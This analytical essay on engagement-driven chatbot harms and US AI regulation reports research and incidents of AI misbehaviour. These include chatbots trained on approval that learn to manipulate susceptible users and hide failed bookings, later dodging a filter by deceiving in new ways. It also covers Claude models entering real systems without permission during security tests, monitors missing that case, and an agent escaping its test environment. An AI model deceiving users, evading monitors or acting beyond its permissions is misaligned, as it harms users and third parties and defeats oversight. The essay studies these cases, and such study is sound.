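*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) accepts the facts in that reply but still calls the system misaligned. A system that predicts and maximises engagement perfectly "has succeeded at the task it was given", but that task is misaligned with people's welfare. On this view, better prediction may make things worse, because the system improves at the wrong task. Openness doesn't solve the problem either, because knowing how a feed influences them doesn't protect people from it. Similarly,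 Vecchione and colleagues found that among people who used chatbots for emotional support, those who recognised overt flattery still felt drawn to it.

Some definitions of misalignment are broad enough to include a chatbot that seeks engagement. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, describes the risk as AI that works against what people want or value, and singles out "the goals of designers or users". Under this definition, a social media feed that pleases its designers is still misaligned if its users regret using it. But so is a slot machine, and calling a slot machine misaligned adds nothing to calling it harmful. The narrower definition, in which a system departs from what its developers intended, is more useful for choosing a remedy. Pressure on the owner can end behaviour the owner wants, but an owner who doesn't want the behaviour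 may already be trying to stop it and not know how.

An owner's goals can also change. A manager who wants revenue may choose clicks as the target and be dismayed when clickbait follows. At that point the clickbait is an accident. If her staff report it and she keeps the target because revenue is up, it becomes a business decision, even though nobody has changed the code. It is becoming harder for chatbot companies to claim that sycophancy is an accident, since Anderson and colleagues call it a predictable result of training on labels that reward affirmation.

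### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Researchers can train a chatbot themselves and watch what it learns, which they can rarely do with a commercial feed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), several months before the GPT-4o episode. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and retrained it in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which a user might reward a bad answer.

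| Conversation | What earned a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A personal problem, such as a temptation to relapse | Support for what the user wanted to do | Encourage harmful behaviour |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about the fault | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice the user enjoyed in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
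| Politics | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

When every simulated user rated answers this way, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Real users vary more, so the researchers repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mix of users, some who rewarded good advice and others who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. It did so even when the details didn't describe those users as gullible.

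The researchers asked the chatbot only to win approval, but it could win the most approval only by manipulating a few people. A company that looked only at averages would probably miss the problem, because 980 of every 1,000 users would be getting good advice. The standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed it.

This is a shorter route to harm than the one Russell described. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns, so the chatbot could not reshape anyone's tastes over months. It learned to identify people whose approval was already easy to win. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. They expect, but did not show, that manipulation will become more effective as training methods for longer conversations improve.

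Attempts to fix the problem interest AI safety researchers more than critics of social media. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model discard harmful conversations before each round of training worked better. But the filter removed only the harm it could recognise, and training still rewarded the chatbot for hiding bad news. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead steered people away from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

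The study used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones themselves. They concede that the set-up for risky choices was unrealistic. They got similar results with other models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

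Later work suggests that targeting depends on the information available to the chatbot. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of these posts.

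Before this training, the model told about 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and didn't rise when there were none. The model also cleared more of the people who had done nothing wrong, so it had become more lenient with everybody, not lost the ability to tell the two groups apart. Asking for honesty barely helped, as the rise was 11 points for people at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

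When the researchers gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in the 2024 study. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and with everyone else less often than before. A chatbot that remembers its users has more information about who wants flattery, so memory could shift a product from flattering everyone mildly towards flattering a few users heavily. Zhang and colleagues didn't test memory, and their users were simulated too.

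### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of competition itself by having two small open models write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked what the models wrote for 1,024 new items in each task.

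The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The underlying rates are small. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback. For the last column, the researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories. That column gives the average relative change across both models and both methods.

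| Flagged behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |

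The 188.6% rise occurred in Qwen, where the number of posts containing disinformation went from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. In Llama, the same training reduced disinformation in posts by more than a quarter. With the second audience, only misrepresentation and populism rose consistently, and populism is a debatable sign of misalignment, since some candidates are populists.

El and Zou argue that the models became less honest in exchange for winning more often, but the sales results for Qwen don't fit this well. With text feedback, its misrepresentation rose by 40%, while its win rate against the untrained model improved by only half a percentage point. Since the added misrepresentation brought few extra sales, some of it may have come from the retraining rather than from the audience's preferences.

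In one part of the study, real people compared pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. That is good evidence that training on a simulated audience made the model more persuasive to human buyers, but it doesn't show that false claims won them over. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, calls the small number of simulated people a significant limitation. El and Zou also point out that real users can check facts and punish fabrication, which might weaken the effect.

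The targets in these experiments resemble ones that developers use in practice. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a working conversational AI whose developers evaluate changes by whether a user comes back within six hours and by engagement over seven days. The paper states that this target "is not user welfare", and that a return within six hours could come from a useful answer or a useless one.

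Models can also adopt a company's priorities without retraining. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials in which eight models judged ambiguous signs of a safety problem. A vague instruction to consider profit made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the signs. An instruction that also warned about the consequences of missing a real danger still raised that likelihood by 5.4 points. Some models didn't change, while others shifted by more than 20 points. In their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the risk and then gave reasons to dismiss it.

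That could be ordinary obedience, since an employee who hears about profit may also become less cautious. The paper argues that the models weren't simply following orders, because an equally forceful instruction about safety changed nothing. But the models may already have been cautious enough that a safety instruction could make little difference. Either way, the company in this scenario expressed a priority without requesting the outcome that followed, and neither obedience nor misalignment alone explains that result.

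### Four cases

Whether a developer wanted a behaviour and whether engagement produced it are separate questions, and real cases give different combinations of answers.

| Case | Did the developer want the behaviour? | Did engagement drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Yes, for longer and more frequent chats | Yes |
| The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | No, by OpenAI's account | Partly |
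| Companion apps that delay goodbyes | Unknown | Possibly |
| Claude models in real systems during security tests | No | No |

Misalignment isn't needed to explain why Meta's chatbot characters seek engagement. Nie and colleagues define their goal as raising engagement, so when the model got people to chat more, it was working as intended. Misalignment in the narrow sense appeared only in details, such as a version that scored well with the reward model but not with users, and Meta corrected those because they hurt engagement. If the product made some people dependent, the fault lies in the goal, which Meta could change at any time.

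The GPT-4o update is a mixed case. OpenAI didn't want a chatbot that praised everything, and withdrew the update within days. But users' approval had influenced both the training and the launch, much as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Approval is only a rough stand-in for engagement. ChatGPT's users were also divided between the two framings. Noshin and colleagues found that some called sycophancy a by-product of training, while others called it a deliberate decision to keep people coming back.

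Outsiders can see that some apps respond to a goodbye with guilt or questions, but not how that behaviour arose. Internal test results from before and after it appeared would probably show whether anyone chose it. A regulator may not need to know. Washington's new law, for example, forbids feigned loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave, regardless of whether anyone chose the behaviour.

The security tests are the clearest case of unintended behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, with no user to please.

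In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that description and said it should have relied less on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the case that worried Anthropic most, researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

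The biased reasoning resembles what Williams and colleagues saw two years earlier. When their chatbot wrote out its reasoning before encouraging a susceptible user, it nearly always justified the encouragement as good for that user. They blamed its training. Anthropic looked for a similar cause but found no single one, and the behaviour didn't become more common during training. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the two cases have the same cause.

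Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other, or tried to hide what they had done. Some of the models tried to stop the exercise. These findings count against the idea that the models were seeking independence. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. In a simulation of the worst case, newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the model in the incident.

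The incentive framing covers speed as well as engagement. A company in less of a hurry might have checked the partner's set-up or tested for this problem earlier. The assessment contains no evidence on that point, although in it Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown of AI development so that safety research can keep up.

### What each framing brings out and hides

The incentive framing focuses on decisions that people made and can reverse. Meta chose engagement as its goal, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update even though some testers thought it felt wrong. The people harmed by such decisions are alive now or have families who can sue. Remedies already exist, and they don't require anyone to understand how a language model forms goals. Courts can order payments, legislators can ban a technique, and auditors can read a company's internal results.

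But the framing encourages people to expect that companies with good motives will build safe systems. Claude carries no advertising, and one of the four models was for internal research and had no users. Removing every commercial reason to hold users' attention would have made no difference to that model, and laws about consumer products might never have applied to it. A charity or a government laboratory could have had the same accident.

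Liability can also miss deception by a model. In the booking experiment, when a filter caught the chatbot's lies, the chatbot learned to mislead people in a way the filter didn't catch. The same could happen if liability led a company to retrain its chatbot against the faults customers complain about. Complaints would fall, and a regulator would probably count that as success, even though the chatbot had become better at leaving people satisfied with bad service. Detecting this requires examining what the model does that the user can't see.

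The misalignment framing is strongest here because it makes people ask what a system learned as well as what its owner wanted, and look for the answer in unusual situations. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It also found that some of its new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Someone who thought only about profit would have little reason to run either test.

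Calling the chatbot misaligned can also obscure its owner's role. "The model learned to flatter" is true, but it leaves out the people who selected thumbs-up ratings, saw the results and approved the launch. If alignment means doing what the developer intends, a chatbot that perfectly serves a harmful business counts as aligned. The label can even shift blame to the customer. *Unmitigated?* reproduces a passage in which IBM lists using an agent for purposes "beyond their intended use" among "misaligned actions", even though a person, not the agent, does this.

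People also bore a good deal of ordinary responsibility for what happened in the security tests. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards of released products, as is usual in such tests, and the test environment wasn't isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had been. The models should still have behaved better, but an outside company whose systems they entered could reasonably complain about the set-up first.

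Incentives also affect how much a company spends on preventing behaviour it doesn't want. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, contrary to the campaigners' picture of a race to the bottom. The supplier may spend too little because much of the benefit goes to others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that diverts part of its owner's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. The owner has a reason to prevent the loss, but when the diversion also harms other firms, investors may not bear the full cost.

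Both papers are theoretical, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They do extend the incentive framing to unintended goals. A company can sincerely want its agents to stay within bounds and still spend too little on keeping them there, because third parties bear part of the damage. In Anthropic's four incidents, the third parties were the owners of the systems that Claude entered.

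## Did the incentive framing crowd out concern about loss of control, or bring it allies?

In September 2025 MIT Technology Review argued that children's unhealthy bonds with chatbots, more than the old fear of a rogue superintelligence, were bringing AI safety to regulators' attention. Consistent with this, the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven chatbot providers that month, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. But state legislators were already working on regulating advanced models. After Governor Newsom vetoed a strict California bill in 2024, legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned to bills that relied less on liability and more on making large developers publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, two weeks after the Senate hearing.

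The term "AI safety" also covers two different problems. Stopping a companion app from flattering teenagers does nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control. Legislators might pass a chatbot law and feel that they had dealt with AI. Or the chatbot cases might make them readier to regulate the same companies' other products, with parents' groups and AI safety groups helping each other. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction doesn't reliably make people worry less about present harms, but legislators and campaign groups, unlike readers, have to decide which bills to push and what to give up for them.

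### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, forced that choice on them, because states were regulating both chatbots and advanced models while Congress had regulated neither. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have put a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most AI laws. Senate rules exclude provisions from such bills if they have little to do with the budget, so the Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

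The moratorium had a mixed set of opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, and AI safety groups wanted to protect the state bills on advanced models. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* covered the revolt among conservatives alongside the California Senate's 28 to 4 vote for SB 243, the companion chatbot bill, which a moratorium would also have endangered.

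Concern about child safety did much to defeat the moratorium, and so helped state bills on advanced models survive. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws. Critics pointed out that a state law could lose the exemption if it placed an undue burden on AI systems, and she soon withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

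Supporters of preemption changed their approach after failing to get it into a defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft was to leave state child-safety laws alone, but the order made no such exception for laws on advanced models. Most later proposals also treated the two kinds of law differently.

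| Proposal | State laws on children and chatbots | State laws on advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would block them, though a late compromise offered an exemption | Would block them |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempts them from the federal law it calls for | No exemption |
| White House package, June 2026 | Offers federal child-safety laws in exchange for preemption | Would block them for three years |
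| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Would leave companion chatbot laws in force | Could override them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Would mostly leave them in force | Would override new rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure |
| Three bills of December 2026 | No override of stronger laws | No override of stronger laws |

The White House package is the clearest attempt to trade one concern for the other. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, describes Blackburn as leading the work on its text. In return for three years without state AI regulation, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital copies of people. Worry about children had led Blackburn to abandon preemption a year earlier, and its supporters were now offering child safety measures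 in exchange for it.

The Great American AI Act came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the bill's preemption of state laws didn't cover what happens after a company deploys a model, so laws on companion chatbots would survive, but three state laws on the developers of advanced models might not. The draft would have replaced those three laws with a federal requirement that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish their own safety frameworks.

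The draft offered AI safety groups something they wanted, but most decided it wasn't worth the preemption of state laws that came with it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. In a statement that ArcaMax carried, he said states had already done far more on issues "like child safety and consumer protections". By DLA Piper's reading, the draft posed little danger to companion chatbot laws, so Steinhauser was using the popularity of one kind of state law to defend states' power to pass another. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) didn't mention children in the main argument, which was that the draft was the best federal framework for advanced models so far but the preemption still made it worse than nothing.

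State officials also kept resisting. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) found in June that states were still legislating on chatbots and children, AI at work, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a leading Republican governor, was among the plan's critics (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*).

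Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that as recently as September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have overridden them, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The three main bills on advanced models now leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call a remarkable shift. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the election could also bring a federal standard.

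### What the coalitions asked for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement didn't mention children or companion chatbots.

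Five months later, nearly the same ban appeared as one of 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration was drafted over several workshops and ratified in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). It calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and a ban on designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without people, or resist shutdown. It also says that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and that AI shouldn't cause compulsive use through "sycophantic validation".

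Several of the principles extend the campaign against social media to AI. Chatbots would have to pass tests before release "like drugs", the comparison Harris and Raskin had made in 2023, but the tests would look for effects such as suicidal thinking. AI systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists would owe clients the same duties as those professionals, a narrower form of what Harris wanted for platforms in 2019. One principle covers both framings by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

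The signatories came from both movements. They included the Center for Humane Technology, Tech Justice Law, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Megan Garcia, as well as Stuart Russell, PauseAI, ControlAI and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to warn about loss of control. Teachers, actors, evangelical leaders and part of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also signed. The length of the list is less informative than its range, because it includes a photography business and a translators' training centre, and some organisations appear twice.

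Signing takes little effort, and a person can sign 33 principles while caring about only three. Project Liberty Institute signed but said that some provisions, including those on liability, would need more work. Groups give better evidence of an alliance when they put staff and money into each other's causes, and AI safety groups have done so repeatedly. Encode, which had campaigned for laws on advanced models, backed SB 1119, a California bill on children's chatbots, and, like the charity Children Now, wanted it strengthened, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In March 2026 DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, aimed at companion apps.

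In this alliance, AI safety groups seem to have done more for child safety than child-safety groups have done about loss of control. The Center for Humane Technology has proposed rules on controllable AI, and consumer groups helped defend states' power to regulate AI, but parents' groups have mostly campaigned about children.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has explained why his side might accept that. He told Canadian members of parliament that he would start with child safety because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to openparliament.ca. Once a law required companies to show that a chatbot didn't greatly increase the risk of suicide in children, legislators could add other tests. A company would have to show that its system couldn't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and later that it couldn't overthrow the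 government.

Tegmark said that about 95% of Republicans and Democrats agreed on child safety. But in the declaration's own web-panel poll of 1,004 likely voters, Hardin reports, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. If those figures are roughly right, voters didn't need the child safety argument to support human control of AI. The argument helps more with legislators, who can meet a bereaved parent and can already picture the law they would pass.

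### Where the money comes from

The Future of Life Institute could afford to take up child safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The institute's advertising campaign for AI regulation, Protect What's Human, has a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The declaration's website sends supporters to the campaign's mailing list.

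Three executives of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, also endorsed the declaration. The network had helped pay for the launch of the Tech Oversight Project in 2022, together with the Economic Security Project, another organisation on the list. Funding can therefore explain some of the cooperation, but it can't easily explain the support of the unions, churches and bereaved parents, who had their own reasons to sign.

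Opponents of strict state AI rules have more money for elections than supporters of safeguards. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes such rules, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so it is hard to describe the fight as one between companies and campaigners. Transformer's reporters expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed what companies and donors spent on the 2026 midterms.

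### Could lawmakers pass chatbot rules and stop there?

A bargain over preemption could leave AI safety groups with nothing even if their allies win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 senators favour preemption in any form, 35 oppose it because they want states to regulate advanced models, and 20 care mainly about children. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Preemption alone gets 45 votes and fails, because the 20 join the 35. If its supporters add a strong child-safety law, the 20 switch sides and the bill passes with 65 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about advanced models.

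The 2025 vote resembled the first half of this example, and the June 2026 package was an attempt at the second. An exemption works similarly, because once a preemption bill spares child-safety laws, parents' groups have less reason to use their limited time fighting it. This is the best argument for crowding out, and it doesn't require anyone to be distracted or confused.

Progress in Congress gives the argument some support. The House passed chatbot rules in June 2026, and a Senate committee has approved the ban on AI companions for minors. By contrast, 11 AI bills that left committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. Yet the bills on advanced models became stronger during the delay.

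| | Who would test models | What the government could do | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
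| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Trahan, with Obernolte no longer formally on the bill |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards the misalignment framing. It would let a federal testing centre require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It also borrows the humane-technology advocates' favourite remedy by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a law, the owners of the systems that Claude entered during its security tests might have had a claim against Anthropic. Apart from the power to order an emergency halt, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

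Neither these bills nor the federal chatbot bills have become law. One chamber has voted on chatbot rules, while the three proposals on advanced models have only just appeared in their present form. A lead of perhaps half a year is too short to show that legislators intend to stop at chatbots.

States have a longer record of regulating both companion chatbots and advanced models. Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on advanced models, and the state's companion chatbot law within two weeks of each other. New York's first rules on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and its governor signed the RAISE Act on advanced models soon afterwards. Companies also won concessions on both. The American Prospect (2026) lists Newsom's veto of a stricter chatbot bill alongside the weakening of the RAISE Act, which lost its ban on unsafe models. When the same companies lobby against both kinds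 of law, their opponents have a practical reason to work together.

Several federal legislators also work on both subjects. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced models a month before they sponsored the ban on companions for minors. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Schiff sponsored a bill on emotional dependence on chatbots six months before he introduced the MONITOR Act. Erin Houchin, who wants app stores to tell apps their users' ages, was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general sued OpenAI over both harm to teenagers and its testing of autonomous agents.

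These overlaps count against crowding out, but they don't show that concern for children produced the bills on advanced models. Some legislators are interested in technology in general. The timing also has a more direct explanation. Bullock traces the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and what it could do in cyberattacks. The White House, which had dismissed such dangers for months, began to take them seriously. OpenAI's agent then escaped its test environment in July.

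Tegmark had recommended that Congress pass a child-safety law first and then extend the precedent to more powerful systems. Congress hasn't passed one, but the bills on advanced models have moved ahead anyway. The Trump administration already in effect approves advanced models before release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and has given their developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Concern about child safety helped protect the states' power to regulate AI in 2025, which is the strongest evidence that it benefited people worried about loss of control. But the cyber capabilities of new models and the July escape probably did more to change minds about federal rules.

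Allies who agree on keeping humans in charge may also divide over whether the states or a federal regulator should ensure it. Fathom, which promotes independent testing, signed the declaration and then endorsed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as Capitol Releases shows. The Foundation for American Innovation says that version would still have overridden some new state rules on advanced models.

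### Is it a moral panic?

On the *All-In* podcast in August 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that talk of "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality while using chatbots, felt like the moral panic over social media updated for AI. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of British newspapers' alarm over fights between groups of teenagers. A moral panic is a public reaction out of proportion to the threat. The threat can still be real, so Sacks's charge could be correct even if chatbots have seriously harmed some users.

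Ambrose makes a similar charge about laws for children, writing that lawmakers reflexively try to protect them from every new technology. Her think tank, ITIF (2025), had earlier argued that bans on AI companions would hurt the young people they are meant to help, and that parents and children need more autonomy, meaning better controls over the products. The organisation takes money from technology companies, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

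Past alarms about comic books and video games are a fair reason to ask for evidence, but they can't show whether this alarm is excessive, because people were also alarmed about cars and cigarettes, with good reason. The answer depends on the specific claim or policy. The charge of excessive alarm has some force against claims that chatbots are causing psychosis or attachment disorders on a large scale, which no study has established, and against a total ban for everyone under 18. It has very little force against a law that requires chatbots to respond properly when someone mentions suicide. Ambrose herself supports safeguards aimed at documented harms.

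The White House undermined the charge that fears about children online were mostly panic when it offered the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification in exchange for preemption. Officials who believed the charge would have been offering laws they considered bad to get one they wanted. They may have thought the trade worthwhile, but it is hard to dismiss public concern while using it to bargain.

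Sacks took a similar view of fears about advanced AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that suited it. He considered both concerns exaggerated, which gave the people who held them another reason to join forces. But evidence for one concern doesn't support the other. A study of flattering chatbots can't show whether an agent would resist shutdown, and the escape of OpenAI's agent doesn't show how a lonely teenager responds to a companion app.

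Groups that use child safety to open the way for other laws take a risk. Tegmark said openly that he chose the subject partly because it could win, and an opponent can quote him to suggest that children are a pretext. If better research found that chatbots do teenagers little harm on average, AI safety groups that had relied on the opposite claim would also lose credibility on loss of control, even though the case for worrying about it would be unchanged.
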